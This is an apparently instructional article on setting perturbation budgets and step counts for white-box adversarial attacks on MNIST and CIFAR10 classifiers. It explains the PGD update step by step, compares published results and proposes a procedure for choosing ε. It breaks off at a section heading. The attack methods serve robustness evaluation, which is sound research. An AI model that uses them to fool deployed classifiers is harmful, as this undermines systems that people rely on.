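# Choosing perturbation budgets and iteration counts for white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR10 classifiers, and comparing the results

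## White-box attacks, their settings and the two datasets

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. A change too faint for a person to notice can fool an image classifier. A white-box attack makes such images using full knowledge of the classifier, including its architecture and weights, and therefore its gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. Researchers mostly use these attacks to measure a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still gets right under attack.

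That share depends heavily on settings the researcher picks. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attack may make to an image. The iteration count, T, is the number of gradient steps the attack takes from one starting point. Papers often set ε to 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and to 8/255 on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Suppose one paper reports 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, another reports 45.8% on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255, and a reader wants to know which defence is better.

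Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported both figures in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used adversarial training on both datasets, which means they trained each network on attacked images with their correct labels, generating new attacks against the network's current weights throughout training. The figures differ by more than 40 points even though the defence method was the same. The dataset, the network, ε and the attack's other settings all differed. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) compared the same two figures and presented the gap as a puzzle, because the best accuracies on unattacked images from the two datasets are within 3 points of each other.

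### The two datasets as an attacker meets them

An MNIST image is a 28 × 28 grayscale picture of one digit, so it consists of 784 numbers. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A CIFAR10 image is a 32 × 32 color photograph from one of ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships, trucks). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an attacker can change 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The CIFAR10 test set also has 10,000 images.

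Pixel values are distributed very differently in MNIST and CIFAR10. MNIST contains greys, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes its images as essentially binary, with each pixel roughly recording "ink" or "no ink". Ding and colleagues plotted the pixel values of both datasets and found a much more continuous spread in CIFAR10.

This matters to an attacker because a classifier can remove small changes to near-binary values by thresholding. If a blank MNIST pixel is raised from 0 to 0.3, thresholding at 0.5 sets it back to 0. In the conference version of their paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) reported something similar in their robust MNIST network. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three had shrunk to a threshold on single pixel values. Thresholds alone were not enough to make a network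 robust, though. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple attack fooled it on every test image. In a photograph, thresholding would also discard intermediate shades that carry useful information.

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most machine-learning code divides by 255 and works from 0 to 1. One step on the first scale is therefore 1/255, or about 0.004, on the second. Mądry and colleagues used both scales in one paper, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST on the 0-to-1 scale and ε = 8 for CIFAR10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Measured on the same scale, the CIFAR10 budget is nearly ten times smaller than the MNIST budget.

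| Strongest white-box attack in Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| ε as printed | 0.3 | 8 |
| ε on the 0–1 scale | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| ε on the 0–255 scale | 76.5 | 8 |
| Iteration count | 100 | 20 |
| Restarts (runs from new random starting points) | 20 | none listed |
| Accuracy without attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Many pipelines introduce a third scale by normalising images before passing them to the network, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR10 at ε = 0.1, but on images preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their 0.1 therefore does not equal 25.5 steps on the image file's 0–255 scale, and converting it requires the preprocessing code. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the current attack library secml-torch, avoids this problem by placing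 the normalisation inside the model, so the attack works on 0–1 images and ε is measured on that scale.

### Threat models and norms

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could refute the claim of robustness. In the white-box case, the attacker knows everything about the model. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which states that a system should stay secure even when its workings are public. White-box attacks are also the more informative test, because a model that resists all of them also resists attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

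The attacker may make any change to an image whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most ε. For example, if an attack turns a three-pixel image with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) into (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), the change is (0.1, 0, −0.2).

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, here 0.2.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, here √(0.1² + 0² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22.

If the attack moves all three pixels by 0.2, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.2, but the ℓ2 norm rises to about 0.35. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, while an ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels. The two norms can differ much more on images with hundreds or thousands of pixels. Moving every MNIST pixel by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, and moving every CIFAR10 value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. A value of ε therefore can't be interpreted without both its norm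 and its scale.

Carlini and colleagues concede that neither norm describes real attackers very well. They defend using these norms, arguing that the limits are exact and that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard attack for a fixed ε is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps. The ℓ∞ version of the update is

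$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π brings the result back into the allowed region. In order, the attack does this:

1. It adds a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel value, which gives the starting image $x^0$.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current image: for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.
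3. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the pixel by α, up for a plus and down for a minus. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves just as far as a pixel with a huge one.
4. It projects: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest permitted value.
5. It clips any pixel that has left the valid range, 0 to 1 or 0 to 255, and returns to the second step until it has taken T steps.

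A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), combines projection and clipping in one formula. On the 0–1 scale, a pixel that began at $x$ and now stands at $x'$ becomes

$$\min\{1,\ x+\varepsilon,\ \max\{0,\ x-\varepsilon,\ x'\}\}.$$

Suppose an MNIST pixel has an original value of 0.10, with ε = 0.3 and a step size of 0.25, which is far too large for real use but keeps the example short. The budget allows values from −0.20 to 0.40, but pixel values can't be negative, so the range is 0 to 0.40. If the random start draws an offset of −0.15, the pixel would move to −0.05, which is invalid, so it starts at 0. At the first step, the gradient for this pixel is 3.1. Its sign is positive, so the pixel moves to 0.25. At the second step, the gradient is only 0.002, but its sign is still positive, so the pixel moves by the full 0.25 to 0.50, and projection brings it back to the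 limit of 0.40. All the other pixels are updated in the same way at the same time, and each new gradient is computed from the current values of all the pixels.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 for their basic MNIST attack. For CIFAR10 they used steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, taking 7 steps during training and 20 in the hardest test. They moved by the sign of the gradient because this makes the step size α easier to choose, since each pixel can move by at most α per step.

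The same attack sits inside adversarial training, which looks for weights that make the loss small even at the worst permitted change δ:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary network training handles the outer minimum.

### Other attacks that appear in the tables

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as an attack that needs little computation and as a demonstration that networks behave very linearly. It works well against undefended models. At ε = 0.25, it gave a simple MNIST classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

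The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced it with steps that changed each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale. BIM is PGD without the random start. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the random start as optional in its PGD attack, so library-based results labeled "PGD" in two papers may come from slightly different attacks.

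DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) are minimum-distortion attacks. They have no fixed ε and look for the smallest change to the input that causes an error. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), DeepFool searches for the smallest ℓ2 change by repeatedly replacing the classifier with a linear approximation. C&W minimises the size of the change together with a penalty that stays high until the classifier errs.

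PGD at ε = 0.3 gives a yes or no for each image, while a minimum-distortion attack gives a distance, the size of the change it needed. A minimum-distortion attack should succeed on every image if it is allowed a large enough change, so a success rate of 100% gives almost no information about the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead. To convert distances into a success rate, the researcher picks a threshold and counts the attack as a failure on every image that needed a larger change. Getting distances from PGD takes more work because it requires a search over ε for each image.

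The rows marked "CW" in the results of Mądry and colleagues are for PGD at the usual fixed ε, with the Carlini–Wagner loss function instead of the ordinary one. Despite the name, these are not minimum-distortion attacks.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it gives one particular wrong label, such as "dog". The untargeted PGD update adds a step to increase the loss for the correct label. The targeted update uses the target label instead and subtracts the step to reduce the loss. Untargeted attacks should be easier, because any targeted success is also an untargeted one, but Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors that one untargeted run misses.

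### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Attack-success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. This rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states the goal and which images count, because some papers exclude images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and others include them. Some defences also try to restore the correct label of an attacked image, and papers on these defences report a recovery rate.

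True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error. An attack tries only a few points in a region with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it may miss errors elsewhere. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and better attacks can only lower it. With the same ε, the MNIST network from the opening example scored 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

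Sometimes the bound is too loose to be useful. Mądry and colleagues also trained a CIFAR10 network on FGSM images alone, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. It scored 95.1% under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unperturbed images, which is a warning sign. Under 7 steps of PGD it scored 0.0%, because it had adapted only to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. This kind of failure often involves gradient masking, where the model can still be made to misclassify images but its gradients no longer guide the attack to those errors.

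An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. A secml-torch tutorial runs three implementations of PGD on one CIFAR10 classifier with identical settings. In the targeted test, with "dog" as the target, two implementations succeeded on all five images and the third on only one. Five images are far too few for a reliable measurement, but rounding is unlikely to explain disagreement on four of them. In the untargeted test, the tutorial's text gives 10 iterations, but its code runs 5.

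## Choosing the maximum perturbation for MNIST and for CIFAR10

The values ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR10 became standard after Mądry and colleagues used them in 2017 without justifying either. The closest thing to an argument for the MNIST value is a footnote in a 2014 paper, which supports 0.25 instead. Neither paper contains a similar argument for 8/255.

### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

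Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST at ε = 0.25 and explained the choice in a 2014 footnote. They reasoned that if a pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", a classifier should cope with changes of ±0.25, a range of width 0.5. They added that people can easily read images changed this much, though they didn't describe any test with readers in the footnote.

At ε = 0.25, a blank pixel can rise from 0 to 0.25 and a fully inked one can fall from 1 to 0.75, which leaves a gap of 0.5 between them. The gap shrinks to 0.4 at ε = 0.3 and to zero at ε = 0.5. The footnote's reasoning therefore still holds at 0.3, but with a smaller margin. It works less well at the edges of strokes, where MNIST has grey pixels. When ε is 0.3, a pixel at 0.4 can move to any value from 0.1 to 0.7, and nobody could tell from that pixel alone whether it was originally ink.

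Goodfellow and colleagues gave no such reasoning for their CIFAR10 value of 0.1. Their general argument about photographs leads to a far smaller number. Image files can't record differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier shouldn't react to them. Following this logic, their best-known demonstration changes a photograph from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by the equivalent of the smallest bit in the file, and the network's prediction changes. The customary CIFAR10 budget is 8/255, so the precision argument doesn't cover it.

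Mądry and colleagues said they wanted the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, meaning that the original and attacked images should look alike to a person. They trained and tested at 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR10, but didn't connect either number to that aim. Writing ε as a whole number was already common for photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites earlier ImageNet experiments with ε between 2 and 32. The CIFAR10 value falls within that range, but Mądry and colleagues don't say whether they took it from there.

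On MNIST, 0.3 is also close to the largest ε at which the standard adversarial training recipe works. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) repeated the training with ε from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, and it failed at every value above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that training failed above about 0.35, where the loss on attacked training images stopped falling.

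This reflects an optimisation procedure and is little evidence of what people can read. The 2020 paper proposes a different weight initialisation so that training can work at larger ε, which would make little sense if the digits became illegible at 0.35. The 0.35 limit does mean that the field's usual MNIST test uses an ε just below the value at which its best-known defence fails. In the plots of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy holds up to the ε used in training, and on MNIST it drops sharply soon afterwards.

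### Ceilings that no classifier can beat

An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5 or more is too large for any purpose when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every pixel value is then within 0.5 of middle grey, so an attacker can turn any MNIST or CIFAR10 image into the same solid grey square, as Carlini and colleagues point out. The classifier has to give that square a single label, which can be right for only one class. With ten classes of about equal size, robust accuracy therefore can't exceed roughly 10%, the level of random guessing.

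Mądry and colleagues used the same argument against an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy on attacked images at ε = 0.7. That paper had tested its networks only with FGSM, which didn't find the grey square or anything else that worked as well.

The largest meaningful ℓ2 budget depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues note that the median MNIST digit is at an ℓ2 distance of less than 9 from the most similar image with a different label. An attacker with a budget of 9 could therefore replace at least half of the digits with genuine images of a different digit. If a paper claims that attacks on its defence require a median ℓ2 perturbation larger than 9, it contains an error.

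The midpoint between two images from different classes gives a stricter limit. Suppose a 3 and an 8 are 9 apart in ℓ2 distance. An attacker with a budget of 4.5 can move either one to the image halfway between them. The classifier gives that image one label, which must be wrong for at least one of the two digits. So for at least half of the MNIST digits, no classifier can protect both the digit and its nearest neighbour from another class against an ℓ2 budget of 4.5.

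Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network at a maximum perturbation of 4.5 and reported quite good accuracy, but they also noted that changes this large could confuse even a person. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a high score at 4.5 may be due as much to a weak attack as to a robust network.

### How long an ℓ∞ change can be

Ceilings and budgets often come in different norms, so it helps to know how large an ℓ2 change an ℓ∞ budget permits. Let δ be the change and d the number of values in the image. If no value moves by more than ε, then

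$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2} \le \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

The two sides are equal when every value moves by the full ε. This is possible within the valid pixel range as long as ε is at most 0.5, because any value between 0 and 1 then has room to move by ε in at least one direction.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | ε on the 0–255 scale | Largest ℓ2 change, ε√d |
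|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | 63.75 | 7.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| MNIST, 0.5 (solid grey) | 127.5 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 8 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR10, 0.1 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR10, 0.5 (solid grey) | 127.5 | 27.7 |

The CIFAR10 row at 0.1, more than three times the usual budget, is for images on the 0–1 scale, so it doesn't apply to the preprocessed images Goodfellow and colleagues used.

An attack at ε = 0.3 cannot turn the median MNIST digit into its nearest neighbour, even though the figure of 8.4 is close to 9. The images are nearly binary, so a distance of 9 corresponds to about 81 pixels that switch completely between blank and ink. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, no pixel can switch completely. The attacker can make a change of about the same length only by spreading it thinly over the whole image.

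For the same reason, an ℓ2 budget of 8.4 allows much more than an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It permits every change that the ℓ∞ budget does, and also lets the attacker switch 70 pixels from blank to ink, enough to draw a new stroke. On CIFAR10, an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 is enough to move three values across their entire range. The formula ε√d gives the smallest ℓ2 budget that covers every change inside an ℓ∞ budget, but the two budgets aren't interchangeable.

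Some papers use the name L2 for a third quantity, the root-mean-square change per pixel. *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (Kou, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports an L2 distortion of 0.142 for the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, which is a Euclidean length of 0.142 × √784, or about 4.0. Comparing 0.142 directly with the ceiling of 9 would make the changes look tiny, but their Euclidean length is close to the midpoint limit of 4.5.

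The number of values in an image also affects how much damage a given ε can do. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n input values and an average weight size of m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by εmn. At equal ε and m, an attack on CIFAR10's 3,072 values changes the output 3.9 times as much as an attack on MNIST's 784. At the customary budgets, the change is larger for MNIST (235m) than for CIFAR10 (96m). This is only a rough guide, because real networks aren't linear and m differs between them, but it shows why copying 0.3 from MNIST to CIFAR10 would produce a much harsher test.

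### A published result past the ceiling

In *ReabsNet*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2017) proposed a three-part MNIST defence. A "guardian" network flags images that look attacked, a modifier alters them until the guardian no longer flags them, and a master network then assigns the label. The paper compares this defence with the network of Mądry and colleagues at ε below 0.3 and below 0.6. Its pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, with solid grey at 0. This range is as wide as the 0–1 scale, so ε means the same on both.

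| Share of images defended at ε below 0.6 | ReabsNet | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 74.4% | 94.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2, untargeted | 98.3% | 58.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2, targeted | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞, untargeted | 99% | 15% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞, targeted | 95% | 43% |

With a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. ReabsNet labels every image it receives, including that square, so its true robust accuracy at 0.6 can't be much above 10%. Chen and colleagues concluded that their model tends to do better at budgets above 0.3, but the 99% accuracy they reported at 0.6 shows that the attack failed to find changes that exist.

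This is because DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks are minimum-distortion attacks, which stop long before they use up a budget of 0.6, and because they targeted only the master network. Chen and colleagues left for future work the case where the attacker also knows about the guardian. The 15% for the older network is the more believable number in that row because it is close to what the ceiling allows.

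### Keeping the true label

The most principled way to choose ε is to ask how large a perturbation can be before people would stop giving the image its original label. Carlini and colleagues note that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that small changes don't change the true class. If an attacker breaks this assumption by turning a 3 into something that people read as an 8, a classifier that still answers "3" is scored as robust, although it is now wrong. Researchers call this an invariance attack, because the classifier's answer stays the same when it should change.

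This criterion does not require the perturbation to be invisible. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* treats the training failures above ε = 0.3 as understandable because the distortion there is clearly perceptible, but a digit behind a visible grey haze is still the same digit. Requiring invisibility would already rule out 0.3, which lets a blank pixel rise by 76 of the 255 grey-level steps.

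For MNIST at 0.3, the evidence in these papers consists of their authors' observations. Carlini and colleagues write that people can often still read digits under noise of that size, which leaves room for exceptions. Noise is also a mild test, because it scatters its changes at random, while an attacker can put all of them where they matter. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can erase any part of a stroke whose pixels are at 0.3 or below, and can draw a new stroke at 0.3 next to old ones that have faded to 0.7. Most digits should remain readable after such changes, but a digit whose identity depends on a faint connecting line may not.

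Carlini and colleagues say that noise with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2 makes most CIFAR10 images completely unrecognisable. That is 51 steps on the 0–255 scale, more than six times the customary 8. This rules out large budgets and shows that the 0.5 ceiling, at which every image can become grey, is far too lenient for photographs. Even a budget of 8/255 may not preserve every label, because some images are hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels before any attack, and a small perturbation may be enough to make a blurry deer look like a blurry horse.

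One weakness of choosing ε by testing with people is that a single value has to serve for the whole dataset. A thick, clear 0 can stay readable after a change that would make a thin 4 unreadable. A researcher can set ε low enough to preserve nearly every label, which makes the test easy for most images, or set it higher and accept that some outputs will be counted as errors even though the original label no longer fits the image. Testing with people also takes time and money, which is probably why so many papers reuse an ε from an earlier paper.

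### Following a benchmark

A strong reason to use a published ε is that robust accuracies measured at different values can't easily be compared. A researcher trying to refute an existing defence must keep to the bound the defence claims. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims to resist ℓ2 changes up to 1.5. An attack that needs a larger change may be interesting, but it doesn't refute the claim.

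The arguments against borrowing a value of ε are that it may never have been justified and that it may not fit a new dataset. *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested a partly quantum neural network on MNIST, CIFAR10 and OrganAMNIST, a set of greyscale medical images. OrganAMNIST and MNIST images both have 28 × 28 values, so the grey ceiling and the ε√d conversion are the same for both. The ink argument doesn't carry over, because the shades between black and white hold much of the information in a medical scan, and a change of 0.3 could wipe out differences that a doctor relies on. Anyone choosing ε for such a dataset should check what its pixel values mean before borrowing the number from MNIST.

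Testing at a single customary ε can also hide a broken defence. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained networks with single-step attacks at a fixed ε, such as 8/255, and then measured accuracy under FGSM at many other values. In a network whose training had gone wrong, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Every change permitted at 2/255 is also permitted at 6/255, so the network could not actually be safer at the larger ε. It had learned to resist steps of particular lengths, which Teymourian and colleagues call epsilon overfitting.

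Testing only at 8/255 with the same single-step attack would have missed this. PGD would also have revealed the problem, as it did for the FGSM-trained CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Running the attack at a few smaller values of ε is an easy extra check, because accuracy should never rise as ε grows.

### Modelling a real attacker

Carlini and colleagues say that a defence meant for security should model a realistic attacker, and that researchers should justify any bound on the perturbation. In that case, ε should depend on how much the attacker can change the input without being caught. Someone who alters a scanned form might need the change to go unnoticed by a clerk, while someone who uploads a picture to an automatic filter might not care how it looks.

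For MNIST and CIFAR10, this approach rarely produces a specific budget. Few people have a reason to attack a CIFAR10 classifier, and a real attacker would also rotate the image, crop it or paste something onto it. The approach is still useful for questioning the choice of norm. Carlini and colleagues suggest that for tasks with binary features, researchers may want to look more closely at the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many features have changed, regardless of by how much. MNIST is nearly binary, so an attacker with a pen who turns a few blank pixels fully black, which an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 doesn't allow, may be more realistic than one who changes every pixel slightly.

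Besides security, Carlini and colleagues list measuring worst-case reliability and measuring the gap between machines and people as reasons to study robustness. For worst-case reliability, ε should reflect the disturbances that the system will meet in use, such as sensor noise or compression. For the comparison with people, the label criterion is the natural choice, because the comparison requires images that a person would still classify correctly.

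### Tuning ε to a target success rate

A researcher can also raise ε until an attack succeeds on a chosen share of images. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, turned this into an explicit procedure. They worked with decision trees on tables of data such as credit records, where no customary ε exists, and remarked that earlier researchers had, as far as they knew, picked the sizes arbitrarily. They defined the adversarial success rate of a model f on a dataset D as

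$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AdvAcc}_f^D(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Acc}_f^D},$$

where Acc is the accuracy without attack and AdvAcc the accuracy under attack at ε. If a model gets 95% right without attack and 85.5% under attack, the success rate is 1 − 85.5/95, or 10%. The formula needs AdvAcc to count only examples that the model labels correctly. Gerlach and colleagues word their definition more loosely, asking only that the label doesn't change. At ε = 0, that would give an AdvAcc of 100% and a negative success rate.

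Their search trains an ordinary random forest, checks whether a successful attack exists for each test example at the current ε, computes η, and adjusts ε. It repeats this until η is close to 10%. They chose a low target because they expected detectors to flag larger changes.

Every correctly classified example has a smallest change that would make the model err, and η(ε) is the share of those smallest changes that are no larger than ε. Tuning ε until η(ε) reaches 10% therefore finds the 10th percentile of these distances. This is a legitimate measurement of the model, similar to the median distance from a minimum-distortion attack.

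Choosing ε to reach a target success rate becomes circular when a paper then presents that rate as a finding. Suppose a researcher raises ε on MNIST until PGD fools the classifier on 90% of the images, does the same on CIFAR10, and reports 90% for both. The matching rates don't show that the two classifiers are equally vulnerable, because the researcher chose ε to produce them. The experiment's only results are the two values of ε needed to reach 90%. The same problem arises if a researcher tunes ε separately for each defence, since every defence then ends up with the same score.

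Gerlach and colleagues avoid this by tuning ε on one undefended model and then testing all the defended models at the same value. They chose the random forest's 10% in advance but measured the rates for the other models. However, on the larger and more complex datasets, deeper trees led to a smaller ε, so two researchers who follow the same procedure with forests of different depths will get different budgets.

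Choosing ε to reach a target error rate is harder for neural networks than for decision trees. A solver can determine whether a successful attack on a decision tree exists, but for a network the researcher has only the attacks that were actually run. A weak attack, such as one with too few iterations, needs a larger ε to reach the same target and would therefore inflate the budget. With FGSM, the target may hardly determine ε. In the ImageNet experiments that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites, the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% while ε ranged from 2 to 32, so a target of 66% could correspond to almost any of those budgets.

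Kou and colleagues' settings show what happens when ε varies between attacks, whatever the reason. Kou and colleagues don't say how they chose their ε values, so we shouldn't assume they tuned them to a success rate. IGSM in the table is their name for the basic iterative method.

| Attack in Kou and colleagues | ε | Attack-success rate | Images recovered by resizing, padding and majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
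| MNIST, FGSM | 0.39 | 53.2% | 36.4% |
| MNIST, IGSM | 0.24 | 91.2% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR10, FGSM | 0.031 | 58.2% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR10, IGSM | 0.031 | 100.0% | 56.0% |

On MNIST, FGSM had the larger budget and still fooled the network on fewer images, so IGSM is clearly the stronger attack on this network. Kou and colleagues also observe that images recover much better from the iterative attacks than from FGSM. But the FGSM images on MNIST were changed by up to 0.39 rather than 0.24, and larger changes are presumably harder to undo. The difference in recovery rates is 35 points on MNIST but 16 on CIFAR10, where both attacks had the same ε. Some of the effect is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the MNIST figures. The choice of ε also affects which images are counted, because Kou and colleagues measure recovery only on images where the attack succeeded.

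### A procedure for choosing ε and defending it

No single method settles the matter for either dataset. A researcher can combine them as follows.

1. Decide what the number is for. To compare a defence with published results, or to attack someone else's defence, use the ε that those results used. To model an attacker, start from what that attacker could do.
2. Fix the norm and the pixel scale before anything else, and check the preprocessing code.
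3. Check the ceilings. An ℓ∞ budget must stay below 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, and for CIFAR10 it should stay well below 0.2. On MNIST, an ℓ2 budget of 9 is impossible to defend against, and anything from 4.5 upwards needs a special reason.
4. Choose ε before looking at how the defence performs. If the choice depends on a success rate, tune it on an undefended model with a strong attack, keep it fixed for every defence, and report the ε as the result of the tuning.
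5. Look at attacked images at the chosen ε, and preferably ask people who haven't seen the originals to label them. Give them some unattacked images as well, because people also make mistakes on those. Use images from a real attack, since random noise is too gentle. If labels change on 5 of 100 images, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so a small test can catch a badly chosen budget but can't certify a good one.
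6. Run the attack at a few values on either side. For MNIST these might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and for CIFAR10 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255. If accuracy rises as ε grows, the attack has a fault or the network has overfitted to one budget.

The written justification for each budget can be short. For MNIST, a researcher might say that ε is 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm on the 0–1 scale, that the value comes from Mądry and colleagues and allows comparison with their results, and that it keeps blank pixels at or below 0.3 and full ink at or above 0.7. For CIFAR10, the researcher might acknowledge that 8/255 is a convention, add that it is far below the level at which noise makes most images unrecognisable, and report how many attacked images were checked and how many had changed labels.

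## Choosing the number of iterations and checking that the attack has converged

After choosing ε, a researcher has to choose the number of attack steps. With too few, the attack misses errors, and the classifier looks more robust than it is. An attack has converged when more steps find no new errors. Papers often give the number of steps in a label such as "PGD-20", for 20 steps, but the label means little without the step size.

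An MNIST attack at ε = 0.3 that starts from the original image and takes 1,000 steps of 0.0001 can move each pixel by at most 0.1, a third of the allowed perturbation. Ten steps of 0.06 could move a pixel from one end of the allowed range to the other with a hundredth of the computation.

### How far the steps can carry a pixel

Each step of ℓ∞ PGD moves a pixel value by at most α, so T steps move it by at most Tα. An attack that starts from the original image has to move a pixel by ε to reach either limit of the allowed range. After a random start, a pixel may begin at one limit and need to get to the other, which is 2ε away. Every permitted image is within reach only if

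$$\frac{T\alpha}{\varepsilon} \ge 1 \ \text{(from the original image)}, \qquad \frac{T\alpha}{\varepsilon} \ge 2 \ \text{(from a random start)}.$$

The ratio Tα/ε is the total step length as a multiple of ε, so it does not depend on the pixel scale. The rule also holds for ℓ2 attacks, where α is the Euclidean length of one step and two permitted images are at most 2ε apart.

Published attacks differ widely in their number of iterations. Dong and colleagues used 20 steps of size 0.15ε in a 2020 benchmark of defences, while a study of capsule-network image classifiers used 1,000 steps on MNIST.

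| Attack | ε | Iteration count | Step size | Total step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, basic | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, long | 0.3 | 100 | 0.01 | 3.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR10, training | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR10, hardest test | 8 | 20 | 2 | 5ε |
| Dong and colleagues | any | 20 | 0.15ε | 3ε |
| Capsule-network study, MNIST | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 33ε |

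Mądry and colleagues state the step size of 0.01 only for their 40-step attack, so the 100-step row is based on the assumption that they used the same step size there. If they did, their 20-step attack on CIFAR10 had more reach, relative to its perturbation budget, than their 100-step attack on MNIST.

The basic MNIST attack can move a pixel by a total of 0.4, which is less than 2ε but enough to cross the allowed range of most pixels. Pixel values can't be negative, so a blank pixel can only take values from 0 to 0.3, and 30 steps of 0.01 cross that range. Forty steps are enough for any pixel that starts at or below 0.1 or at or above 0.9, which includes most pixels in a nearly binary image. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can range from 0.2 to 0.8 and would need 60 steps. In a photograph, a typical pixel is more than 8 levels away from pure black and pure white, so it has the full range of 16 levels,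 of which the CIFAR10 training attack covers 14.

### Why a long enough attack can still fail

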